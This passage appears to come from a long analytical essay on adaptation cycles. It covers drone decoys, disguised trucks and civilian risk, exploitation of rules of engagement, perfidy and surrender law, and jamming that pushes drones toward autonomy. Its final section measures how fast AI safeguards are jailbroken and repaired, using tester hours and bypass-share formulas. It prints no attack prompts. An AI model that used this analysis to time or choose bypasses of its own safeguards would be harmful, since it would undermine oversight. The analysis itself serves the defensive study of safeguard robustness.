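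The same prices determine how much a good classifier is worth. Suppose fifty armed drones accompany the fifty decoys. A defender with only missiles could save $25 million by ignoring every decoy, so it would be strongly tempted to trust a classifier. If that classifier mistook one armed drone in ten for a decoy, five would get through. A defender with enough Stings would save only $125,000 by ignoring the decoys, too little to justify risking a hit on a power station. Cheap interceptors therefore reduce the need for accurate recognition, if they can reach their targets. Ukraine's mobile gun teams were a cheap and effective defence against Shaheds until the Shaheds began flying thousands of feet up.

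Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues that cheap attack drones and weapons with automatic threat recognition create a demand for ground decoys that are merely "good enough". Ukrainian brigades, and even single batteries, often use their own decoys. American Patriot battalions have none, and more senior headquarters hold the authority to use them.

### From paint to heat, movement and radio

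Maurin expects a new fake signature to work best when the enemy first encounters it. Once a system has been trained on confirmed examples, Maurin expects it to label the signature as fake, but cautions that neither outcome is automatic. Maurin also hypothesizes that even a decoy the system rejects might use up an analyst's attention or some of the classifier's capacity.

Once a recogniser has learned what a fake looks like, the next fake has to imitate something else. Newdick notes that paint which confuses an ordinary camera may not affect an infrared one, especially at longer wavelengths. According to an expert comment in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), the result depends on how a drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint also hides heat.

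*Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reports that Russia has imported about €110 million worth of inflatable decoy aircraft, tanks, air-defence systems and other equipment, mostly from China. The decoys are meant to attract Ukrainian reconnaissance drones and draw attacks away from real vehicles. The best ones can also imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and deceive radar.

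As a general rule, a decoy must imitate the signature the enemy is searching for, according to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. A fake radio only has to transmit something convincing, so it can be much cheaper than a real one. Generative AI may make some of these fakes easier to produce. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) describes its use to fake text and audio messages and to create "ghost" electronic signatures for forces that don't exist.

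Movement is harder to fake than colour. An inflatable tank that stays in one field for a week looks suspicious even if it gives off heat, and so does a fire team that never changes position. Newdick describes how AI drones could tell moving vehicles from stationary ones to avoid wasting attacks on wrecks. Drones that ignored stationary vehicles would avoid many simple decoys, but they would also spare a real truck whose driver parked whenever a drone came near.

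Adding sensors involves a similar trade-off. If a drone attacks only when its camera and its heat sensor agree, a decoy has to fool both, but a real truck can escape by hiding from either one. If detection by one sensor is enough, trucks are harder to hide, but decoys work more easily. The drone's owner must decide which error is worse, and the enemy can then prepare for that choice.

### The cost to civilians

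Stripes make a military truck look unlike other vehicles, so a retrained model could distinguish it from civilian traffic more easily than before. Disguising the truck as a civilian vehicle makes this harder. Khomenko's *Russian Military Hides Supply Trucks as Civilian Vehicles to Evade Ukrainian Drones* cites June 2026 reports by Krymskyi Veter, a group that monitors occupied Crimea. The group reported that Russian forces had repainted a Ural military truck to look like a civilian dump truck and had begun using civilian transport to deliver fuel.

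In an invented example, 100 military trucks and 900 civilian vehicles, including 60 dump trucks, use a road each day. A recogniser marks 90% of the military trucks and 1% of the civilian vehicles as targets. The army then disguises half its trucks as dump trucks, and the recogniser can't tell them from real ones. The recogniser's owner can keep treating all apparent dump trucks as civilian, or can mark half or 90% of them as targets.

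| Situation | Military trucks missed | Civilian vehicles marked as targets |
|---|---|---|
| Before the disguise | 10 | 9 |
| Treat dump trucks as civilian | about 55 | 9 |
| Mark half of all dump trucks | about 30 | about 38 |
| Mark 90% of all dump trucks | 10 | about 62 |

The owner can hold one error rate steady only by letting the other rise steeply, and a compromise raises both. More pictures of dump trucks wouldn't help against a good disguise, because the pictures would no longer show the difference. The owner would need other evidence, such as where a truck had loaded or what it was travelling with. A civilian tanker carrying army fuel may have no disguise to detect, because it really is a civilian tanker.

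An operator who has to approve each strike may reject some of the targets that the machine wrongly identifies. But the operator is often looking at the same picture as the machine, and a good disguise can fool both. The law of war treats feigned civilian status differently from ordinary camouflage, but that distinction does not help a recogniser tell the vehicles apart. When military vehicles are disguised as dump trucks, the drivers of real dump trucks bear much of the added risk of being attacked by mistake.

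## What happens to rules of engagement when the enemy knows them?

Disguising a military truck as a dump truck protects it only from an enemy that is trying to spare dump trucks, so the disguise exploits the enemy's restraint as well as the limits of its cameras. An army can also exploit restraint without hiding anything. If it parks a rocket launcher beside an occupied block of flats, an enemy drone may identify the launcher correctly, but its operator may have orders not to attack, and a better camera wouldn't change those orders.

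### Using an enemy's restraint

An army that places weapons among civilians relies on the enemy's duty not to cause excessive civilian harm, and troops who pretend to surrender rely on the duty to spare people who give up. An opponent can also stay just below the threshold for a response. American troops are allowed to defend themselves against a hostile act or hostile intent, so an opponent who knows this has a reason to look harmless until the last moment.

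Suppose a warship's crew may fire on any small boat that comes within 500 metres. Every day, a few boats speed towards the ship and turn away at 510 metres. None of them gives the crew grounds to fire, but the boats' owners learn how the crew reacts, and the crew comes to see fast approaches as routine. When an attack comes, a boat travelling at 20 metres per second covers the last 500 metres in only 25 seconds.

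Governments face a similar problem outside war. *Ukraine's Drone War*, Kasapoğlu's report for the Hudson Institute, mentions repeated Russian drone probes against several European countries. A government that shoots at every intruding drone risks escalating a minor incident, but if it holds back, it shows Russia how much it will tolerate.

### Iraq in 1991 and 2003

The duty to accept surrender can be a heavy burden even when nobody is exploiting it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers surrendered by the tens of thousands, and commonly cited totals reach 70,000 or more. *Surrender as a Weapon* (2026), an Articles of War piece by the US Army lawyer Brian Jones, describes how combat units had to improvise because they had not planned to guard, feed and move so many prisoners. The Iraqis gave up because they were demoralised and losing, but Jones imagines a future enemy who orders thousands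 of expendable troops to surrender in the first hours of a war to slow the other side down.

Those surrenders would be genuine, so the ban on false surrender would not apply. The US Law of War Manual also says troops may not refuse a surrender because guarding or caring for the prisoners would be inconvenient. Jones is extrapolating from past wars and gives no example of an army doing this on purpose.

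Iraqi forces deliberately exploited American and British restraint in 2003. Human Rights Watch, which sent investigators to Iraq within weeks of the fall of Baghdad, reported in *Off Target* that Iraqi forces had used human shields, misused the red cross and red crescent emblems, and placed military equipment in mosques and hospitals. Iraqi soldiers also wore civilian clothes, which made it harder for American and British troops to tell them from civilians.

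Such tricks could endanger civilians later. On 29 March 2003, near Najaf, a taxi driver waved American soldiers over as if he needed help, then set off a bomb that killed four of them. Iraq identified the driver as a soldier. Two days later, American troops at another checkpoint in the area fired on a van that did not stop, killing at least seven women and children. Nobody can prove that the bombing caused the shooting, but it gave soldiers a strong reason to treat the next unfamiliar vehicle as a threat, which made false positives more likely.

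### What the law prohibits

The main treaty rules on these tricks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, though it accepts many of the same rules. Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy through perfidy, which means leading the enemy to believe that the law entitles them to protection, or obliges them to protect someone else, while intending to betray that belief. The article's examples include feigning surrender, wounds or civilian status, and misusing the emblems of the United Nations or a neutral state.

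The same article permits ruses, which mislead an enemy without abusing the law's protections. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Striped trucks and foam drones are therefore lawful, but a soldier who raises their hands to draw enemies into an ambush commits perfidy.

The disguised dump truck is a harder case because Article 37 lists feigning civilian status as an example of perfidy but prohibits perfidy only as a way to kill, injure or capture. A disguised truck that only delivers fuel may fall outside that ban.

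Article 51(7) bans human shields. An army may not use the presence or movements of civilians to protect military targets from attack, or direct their movements for that purpose. But under Article 51(8), one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians, including the duty to take precautions.

Human shields therefore don't make a target completely immune. An attack on the launcher beside the flats can still be lawful if the attacker takes the required precautions and the expected civilian harm is not excessive relative to the military advantage. Each additional civilian nearby makes the attack harder to justify, which is why shields can work against an enemy who follows the law. Article 50 also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so an opponent can gain just by creating doubt.

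Without Article 51(8), an army could treat any enemy violation, real or alleged, as permission to attack civilians who may have had no say in where the enemy placed its launchers.

### Rules written into software

A commander can write some of these limits into a weapon's software. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014) offers an early sketch. One of its ten rules blocks any attack that the laws of war or the rules of engagement forbid. Another has the weapon keep tracking, but not attack, a target that complies with a demand to surrender. A third has the weapon attack whoever commits a hostile act.

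Software applies such rules the same way at any hour, which tired crews like the one at Tower 22 can't do. But this consistency also helps an opponent. Suppose software enforced the warship's threshold, and an opponent knew only that it was between 0 and 1,000 metres. Each well-chosen approach by a cheap uncrewed boat could halve that range, so ten approaches would locate the threshold to within about a metre. A human crew's reactions would vary too much for such precision.

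Mistakes also spread differently among drones than among human crews. If a trick fools about 30 of 100 human crews, the other 70 can warn their colleagues. If 100 drones run the same software in similar conditions, the trick will tend to work on all of them or none, so an opponent who has tried it once has a good idea whether it will work on the rest. The owner can correct every copy with one update if it notices the trick and can reach the drones.

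The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay give the best-known account of what opponents will target. Their *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) argues that AI makes statistical prediction cheaper and therefore makes good data and clear human judgment more valuable. Prediction here means filling in missing information, such as whether an object is a tank, and judgment means deciding what matters and what to do about the answer. Their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), treats rules of engagement as a form of judgment because they limit how a force may pursue its aims. If people can define those limits precisely in advance, a machine can apply them repeatedly.

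The essay sorts military tasks by the quality of the data and the difficulty of the judgment.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment people can define in advance | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

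An opponent can change where a task belongs in this table. Hiding equipment or feeding false information to sensors gives the machine worse data. Putting a launcher beside a school makes the judgment harder, even if the machine has identified everything correctly. The 2020 essay says that "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem". In The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay add that whatever makes a force strong becomes an attractive target, so enemies will attack its data and the coherence of its judgment.

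Articles of War's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) urges the United States to secretly corrupt the data that adversaries use to train military AI. The proposal shows that strategists see data as a target, but it doesn't show that such an attack would work. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner, 2026) also lists corrupted data and deception by enemy AI among the reasons that AI won't end strategic surprise.

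Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect opponents to challenge the rules themselves. If an automated force follows strict rules of engagement, its enemies may try to change public views about what makes the use of force legitimate, a problem that no software update would fix.

### Recognising surrender

In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015), a philosopher of military robotics, predicted that machines would struggle to recognise surrender, perhaps for several decades. Identifying a soldier is easier than seeing that the soldier has dropped a weapon, left cover and raised both hands. Signals of surrender also vary between countries and types of unit, so Sparrow argued that a machine would have to interpret intentions. If it could not recognise perfidy, enemy troops could feign surrender whenever it threatened them and resume fighting once it had gone.

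*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) disputes much of this. Under Additional Protocol I, soldiers who want to surrender must express that intention clearly, and their enemies don't have to guess it. The article says that machines can reliably recognise gestures such as laying down arms and raising hands, and that some existing autonomous platforms can already do so. This is a good answer to the worry about genuine surrender, but a weaker one to perfidy, because a soldier who fakes surrender makes the same gestures.

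Trying to detect false surrenders could be dangerous. Suppose a machine flags 80% of false surrenders and wrongly flags 10% of real ones. If 2 surrenders in every 100 are false, it will flag about 11, and nearly 10 of those will be real. A weapon that attacked everyone the machine flagged would mostly kill people who were really surrendering. If the enemy faked half of all surrenders, the machine would flag 45 in every 100, of which 5 would be real. The machine's error rates are the same in both cases, but the share of flagged surrenders that are real depends on how often the enemy fakes them.

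Sparrow considers three standards for how well a machine should recognise surrender: as well as soldiers actually do, as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. The lowest is easier to defend than it sounds, because human troops often fail to recognise surrender. But a machine could match their average record in past battles and still fail badly against an enemy who had studied its particular weaknesses.

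Even a genuine surrender to a machine may be hard to complete, because a drone can't take prisoners. Sparrow notes that soldiers could give themselves up to escape an attack, knowing that nobody was close enough to collect them. They might be entitled to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time. Their enemies could then suspect every surrender to a machine.

Better signals might help. Sparrow discusses beacons that military units could carry to signal surrender, but doubts that they would entirely solve the problem. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) would put more of the responsibility on the attacker by having autonomous weapons use their sensors to recognise people who are wounded, surrendering or unarmed. A machine could probably recognise a beacon more easily than a gesture, but an enemy could also use one to fake surrender.

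In Ukraine, people have handled this problem by watching through the drone's camera. Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023) discusses the Ukrainian project "I Want to Live", which invited Russian soldiers to surrender to drones. According to United24 Media's *Ukrainian drone units forced over 100 Russian soldiers to surrender this winter*, Ukraine's defence minister counted more than 100 such surrenders in the winter of 2026. Footage shows operators keeping the soldiers in view while guiding them to Ukrainian positions. The minister has an interest in publicising these cases, but they show that the method can work while the operator is connected to the drone.

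### How jamming removes the operator

If a drone has to abandon its attack whenever it loses contact with its operator, the enemy can stop it by jamming the radio link. The requirement for human control, which protects people from a machine's mistakes, then also gives the enemy a dependable defence. Sparrow noted in 2015 that weapons which needed human permission could not attack where communications were unavailable.

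Russian jamming has pushed Ukraine towards automation. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) describes a pilot known as Mex, who attacked what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and said this would have been impossible without AI guidance. Trench Art, a website that covers the war, reports that AI targeting spread widely among short-range explosive drones in 2025 and reached longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. In August 2026, an analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment told 24 Канал that drones could finish their missions after jamming had cut the link (*Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026).

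How much control this removes depends on when the machine takes over. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), a Ukrainian ministry describes drones that switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach. If a person has already chosen the target, the drone carries out that person's decision, but nobody can cancel it. At 90 kilometres per hour, a drone that loses its link 500 metres from the target flies for another 20 seconds. In that time, a civilian may walk into view or a soldier may surrender.

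A drone that looks for its own target after losing contact removes much more human control, because no person has approved that target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely on their own.

An exception may have occurred before then. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Ten drones reportedly cut their own communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without human approval. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

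An autonomous attack might leave no video or operator's log, so investigators would struggle to establish whether it was lawful or how often such attacks happen. Small Wars Journal warns that units may start treating these attacks as normal before governments have approved them. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting completely.

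Armies have other ways to respond to jamming. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, based on 38 interviews, reports that small drones mainly used two radio bands in 2023 but had spread across about 300 to 1,200 megahertz by 2025. Jammers along the front could not cover the whole range. Some drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the operator in control and is unaffected by jamming. Ukraine's naval drones have relied on satellite links, and Kasapoğlu considers it an advantage that people could steer them and adapt throughout a mission.

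Russia is also pursuing both autonomy and cable control. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Russia is testing a fibre-optic version of its Molniya attack drone, and that cheap jamming loses its value as drones become either autonomous or cable-controlled. Jamming therefore creates pressure to remove the operator but doesn't make removal inevitable. Much depends on whether a cable or another link can do the job at a similar cost.

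Russian jammers protect Russian soldiers from many drones, but they also encourage Ukraine to build drones that can't respond to a late surrender. The same soldiers may later face those drones.

This complicates Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument. They expected full automation mainly in areas such as logistics and administration, where data is good and goals are clear. Jamming has instead encouraged automation in targeting, which Goldfarb and Lindsay considered risky. Human judgment may still matter as much as they predicted, but people have to exercise it earlier, when they choose the target or decide where to send the drone.

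### Looser rules, secret rules or published limits

One argument for looser rules is that strict ones give enemies an incentive to hide behind civilians. If an army never attacks a launcher beside a block of flats, its enemies will put more launchers beside flats. Strict limits can then endanger the civilians they are meant to protect, as well as the soldiers who follow them. If human shields stopped working, fewer commanders might use them. Rules of engagement are often stricter than the law requires, so a government can loosen them somewhat without breaking any treaty.

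This argument assumes that the enemy uses shields only to prevent attacks. An enemy may also gain from an attack that kills civilians, because the deaths can turn allies and voters against the attacker. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect opponents of AI-equipped forces to present more "morally fraught targets" and to attack political cohesion. Against such an enemy, looser rules could lead to more civilian deaths without making shields less attractive.

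Loosening rules under pressure can also weaken discipline. When German troops surrendered in enormous numbers in 1945, the United States classified many as "disarmed enemy forces", outside the normal framework for prisoners of war. Jones sees this as a warning about how an overburdened army behaves, and recommends that armies prepare for mass surrender instead of weakening the law. If a rule lapsed whenever the enemy cheated, frightened soldiers would also have to decide under fire whether the enemy had cheated.

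The United States already keeps parts of its rules of engagement secret, which is a more moderate option. An enemy that doesn't know the warship's threshold for firing will find it harder to stay just outside it, at least until the enemy has seen the ship fire or hold back a few times. The ship's owner could slow this learning by varying the threshold unpredictably, much as an AI service can choose its checks at random.

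Basic protections are different, because they work only if people know about them. Soldiers are unlikely to surrender unless they believe the enemy will spare them. Sparrow points out that surrender also saves lives on the winning side, because troops who surrender stop fighting. An army that kept its treatment of prisoners secret, or spared them at random, would give its enemies a reason to fight to the death.

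Militaries therefore have good reason to publish protections while keeping some triggers for self-defence secret. Even those triggers may need a public warning. If the warship keeps its 500-metre limit secret, attackers have to discover it, but fishermen may also cross it unknowingly. The warship could instead warn all boats to stay 1,000 metres away and keep secret the distance at which it will fire.

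## How fast do safety measures wear down?

The warship's secret firing distance protects it only until attackers have watched the ship often enough to work it out. People who estimate how long such protection lasts often measure different events. A tester who reports six hours usually means the time until someone first got past a safeguard, while an army that reports six weeks may mean the time until enemy jamming had made a weapon ineffective along a whole front.

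### Four clocks

An adaptation cycle is the time between when a safety measure is fielded and when the other side has an effective response. Its length depends on how long someone takes to find the first bypass and how long that bypass takes to spread. What happens next depends on how long the owner takes to detect and repair the bypass. The bypass spreads while the owner is trying to detect it, and wider spread usually makes it easier to detect.

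Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. By Friday the US government had learned of the Amazon researchers' bypass and issued its export controls, so the first bypass took three days at most. Detection was quick because the people who found the bypass reported it, which a criminal would not have done. Nobody could use the bypass during the suspension that followed, because the model was unavailable. Switching off a service ends the danger at once, but a slow repair leaves customers without the service for longer.

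Even the date of a first bypass can be disputed. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reports that soon after Fable 5 launched, a researcher claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic replied that some of the researcher's examples did not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Someone who counts any answer that looks forbidden as a bypass will record a much shorter time to first bypass than someone who counts only dangerous help.

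How fast a jailbreak spreads depends on what its finder does with it and how much skill it requires. In Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks, a technique that is already public gets the full score for how easily others can obtain it. A technique scores zero on this measure if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Anthropic can also raise the final grade if a fix will take a long time.

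A developer cannot repair downloaded copies of an open-weight model, however quickly it learns that someone has bypassed the safeguards. Gülen (2025), in *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1*, reports that a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator bypassed the safeguards of OpenAI's first two open-weight models since 2019 within hours of their release.

### The share of time a bypass works

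Let B be the average number of days an opponent needs to find a bypass, and R the average number of days the owner then needs to detect and repair it. The safeguard holds for B days and fails for R days, and then the search starts again. The opponent therefore has a working bypass for this share of the time:

R / (B + R)

If the opponent takes 30 days to find a bypass (B) and the owner takes 10 days to close it (R), the opponent has a working bypass for 10 days in every 40, or 25% of the time. If better tools cut B to 15 days, the share rises to 40%. The owner can bring it back to 25% by cutting R to 5 days.

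The formula assumes that the opponent stops searching while a bypass works. If a more determined opponent keeps searching and each new bypass relies on a different flaw, this opponent finds one every B days and can use it for R days. The share is then R / B, as long as R is smaller than B.

| Days to find a bypass (B) | Days to detect and repair it (R) | Share of time, if the search pauses | Share of time, if the search continues |
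|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 25% | 33% |
| 15 | 10 | 40% | 67% |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 33% |

If R is as long as B, an opponent who never stops searching always has a working bypass.

People who wait for others to publish a method have less time to use it. Suppose someone discovers a new bypass every 40 days, and each one becomes public four days after discovery and is repaired by the owner six days later. People who wait for publication can then use a bypass for only 6 days in every 40, or 15% of the time.

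R is an average, so one bypass that goes unnoticed for a long time can raise it sharply. Suppose an owner repairs nine bypasses in one day each but takes 91 days to notice and repair a tenth. The average is then 10 days. If the owner never discovers the tenth bypass, it will calculate an average of one day from its records.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has measured how long its expert testers take to find universal jailbreaks. In the best-known comparison, it tested two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests related to biological misuse. The testers needed 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

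The two figures measure somewhat different things. The testers spent the 10 minutes on the earlier system finding and applying a weakness that was already public, but they spent the seven hours on the later system developing a new jailbreak. The first figure is therefore closer to a measure of how quickly a known attack spreads, and the second to a measure of how long it takes to discover a new one. The later safeguards were clearly better, but the factor of 40 probably overstates how much harder it had become to invent an attack.

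Results also varied widely among systems of about the same age. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher whose team at UK AISI runs these tests, gives several examples. One model took about five hours to break on a narrow set of biological requests but only about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Models from different providers took from 30 minutes to five hours. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

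Davies attributes the better results to the money and effort companies put into particular safeguards, not to smarter models. In a public competition, models' scores on a science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. The UK AI Security Institute adds that some kinds of misuse are easier to block because they resemble fewer legitimate requests. A company can therefore report strong protection against biological misuse while users post embarrassing answers from its models on other subjects.

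Tests in 2026 focused more on hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, so there is no independently confirmed repair time.

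UK AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of attack and repair on a GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI's safety document for the model family, *GPT-5.6*, says the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours, and that these appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to fix each reported jailbreak before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

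OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model, on 3 September 2026. Four private companies that tested it found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get blocked help from the model without making it much worse at the task. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with attack code, and the company then added protections against them.

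| System | Misuse tested | Testers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two unnamed systems, 2024–25 | Biological | UK AISI | 10 minutes, using a public weakness |
| Later of the two | Biological | UK AISI | Over 7 hours, using a new jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Hacking | UK AISI | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Hacking | UK AISI | Success in every round, often within hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Mainly hacking | Four private companies | No jailbreak that met the criteria |

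The table doesn't show a single trend. Companies had defended biology first and most heavily, so the six hours on hacking in 2026 doesn't mean that safeguards had got worse since the seven hours on biology. The Astra result comes from different testers who used a stricter definition of success, and its significance depends partly on how long they searched.

### From expert hours to calendar days

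Seven hours is one working day for a professional tester. A hobbyist who works ten times more slowly and has two free hours a week would need 35 weeks to break the same safeguard. But if 100 such hobbyists search independently, and each is as likely to succeed in one hour as in any other, the first will break it after about two and a half days on average.

Testers also have advantages that most opponents lack. For GPT-5.6, they could read the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations and the exact policy it applied, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. In a 2025 collaboration, OpenAI let the institute switch off some protections to examine others separately. An outsider sees little more than refusals and may lose an account after too many of them. A similarly skilled opponent would therefore probably need more hours than the published figures.

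OpenAI worries less about jailbreaks that work on only one task, because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. Someone who needed a new jailbreak for each exchange would make slow progress. This protection would not apply to a request that needs only one answer.

Gaps in the public record also bias estimates of how fast safeguards wear down. People who break a safeguard on its first day tend to announce it, while those who try for a month and give up rarely do, so reported times to a first bypass look shorter than the time a typical opponent would need. Bypasses that opponents keep secret may last longest, so reported times to detection and repair are probably too short as well.

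A safeguard on a leading model can be useful even if it eventually fails. The UK AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the period between when defenders know about a dangerous capability and when malicious people can practically use it. In 2025 open models were four to eight months behind closed ones, so a safeguard that held for six months could cover much of the time before a comparable open model appeared. This would help if defenders used that time to repair software or prepare hospitals.

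### Weeks and months in Ukraine

Wartime estimates are in calendar time and usually describe changes that many units have already adopted. Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the think tank CNA, concluded in summer 2025 that Russia and Ukraine were developing new drones and defences against them in cycles of two weeks to three months. The Center for European Policy Analysis also cites the war correspondent David Kirichenko, who said the cycle typically took a few months but sometimes only a few weeks. Quick changes included switching radio frequencies to avoid jamming.

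CEPA describes one such cycle in the winter of 2025. Most Ukrainian drones had ordinary daylight cameras, which work badly in fog, so from October the Russians waited for fog before advancing in armoured vehicles. In early November they broke through the Ukrainian lines around Pokrovsk. Ukraine then fitted many more of its drones with thermal cameras, which can detect vehicles' heat through fog.

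Russian gains peaked at around 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the month. The whole cycle took about three months. CEPA attributes the decline to the cameras, but Russian losses, which reached 35,000 killed and wounded in December, may also have contributed.

CEPA's article also says that the US Army has a three- or four-year development cycle. If an enemy needed three months to counter a weapon and the army needed three years to respond, the weapon would be compromised for 36 months in every 39, or 92% of the time. If both sides needed three months, it would be compromised 50% of the time.

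The best-known measured decline is that of Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024), a blog post, quotes a statement to Congress by Daniel Patt, a co-author of the Hudson Institute's report on learning in war. Patt said 70% of the shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% did six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. He also said new weapons generally stay at peak efficiency for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear.

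Confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post show a slower decline in effectiveness, from more than 50% to less than 10% over several months. The difference matters for anyone planning a repair. If effectiveness fell by a constant percentage each day, Patt's figures mean that it halved about every 12 days, while a fall from 50% to 10% over four months would mean that it halved about every 52 days.

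The later Ukrainian figures are also based on far fewer shots. Crews had less reason to fire a shell that kept missing, and Ukraine eventually stopped using some of the affected weapons. In both accounts, jamming still removed most of the shell's value within months, as we would expect from Tattar's argument that advantages are short-lived. But the shell depended mainly on a GPS signal that the enemy could disrupt over a wide area. A single jammer can affect every shell that passes through its range, whereas each person who wants to use a jailbreak has to get hold of it first.

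### How detectors age

To measure how a detector ages, researchers have to leave it unchanged and test it on increasingly recent attacks. Studies of malware detectors often do this by training on programs from one period and testing on programs from later months. The detectors generally become less accurate as malicious software changes, and retraining them on recent examples restores some of the lost accuracy.

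How often a detector is retrained affects how far its performance falls. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks at first and loses a twentieth of its current catch rate each month. After a year without retraining, it catches about 51%. If retraining restores it to 95% every three months, it never falls below about 81%. In practice, a retrained detector would start a little below 95%, because the owner needs time to collect and label new attacks. It would also learn little from attacks that nobody had noticed.

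AI companies publish more about the opposite test, in which they try old attacks on new safeguards. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI retested earlier jailbreaks and found no significant loss of protection against them. Such regression tests can show that an update hasn't undone an earlier repair, but not how quickly new attacks would have weakened an unchanged safeguard.

OpenAI also runs several models against the same fixed collection of jailbreaks. The percentages show how often each model resisted.

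| Type of request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biological misuse | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Hacking | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

Astra did far better than its predecessors, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the improvement on hacking to new training techniques. But the collection doesn't change in response to Astra, and Nasr and colleagues showed that such fixed tests can badly overstate protection. The results also don't show that GPT-5.5's protection had decayed since its release. Showing that would require comparing the same model's performance against jailbreaks known at launch and against those discovered later.

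OpenAI stopped a known jailbreak of GPT-5.6 in testing by strengthening the model's safeguards. Before the change, the company's best automated jailbreak let the model complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks. Afterward, the same jailbreak let it complete none. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83% of the tasks under the jailbreak, almost exactly as many as without it. The failures were therefore due to the safeguards rather than to any loss of ability caused by the jailbreak. Because OpenAI already knew about this attack, the result is only weak evidence of how well the safeguards would stop a new one.

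### Does AI shorten the cycle?

AI tools have made it faster to search for bypasses. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Companies use automated searches too. OpenAI spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100, a type of AI chip, looking for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. With 10,000 of these chips, that search would take about three days.

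A search like this helps the owner most before release, when nobody outside can exploit what it finds. Few criminals could afford so much computing power, and OpenAI's searches on Astra also had access to the model's own reasoning and to internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't see. UK AISI's testers still found jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round. An owner who uses AI to search has to find and repair most of the serious weaknesses, while an opponent needs to find only one that remains.

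AI may also speed up repair by producing examples of an attack to train a classifier on. But people still have to confirm that the reported attack works, decide how many more honest requests they are willing to block, and check that the new version is running properly. The configuration problem with GPT-5.5 delayed that last step. OpenAI's round-the-clock response team for Astra should shorten some of the delays, but the company has not published an average repair time that would show by how much.

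Kirichenko attributes the speed of adaptation in Ukraine to close contact between developers and soldiers. Neither this explanation nor Bendett's estimate separates the effect of AI from that of cheap parts, wartime urgency and short supply lines, so the pace in Ukraine is weak evidence that AI speeds up adaptation.

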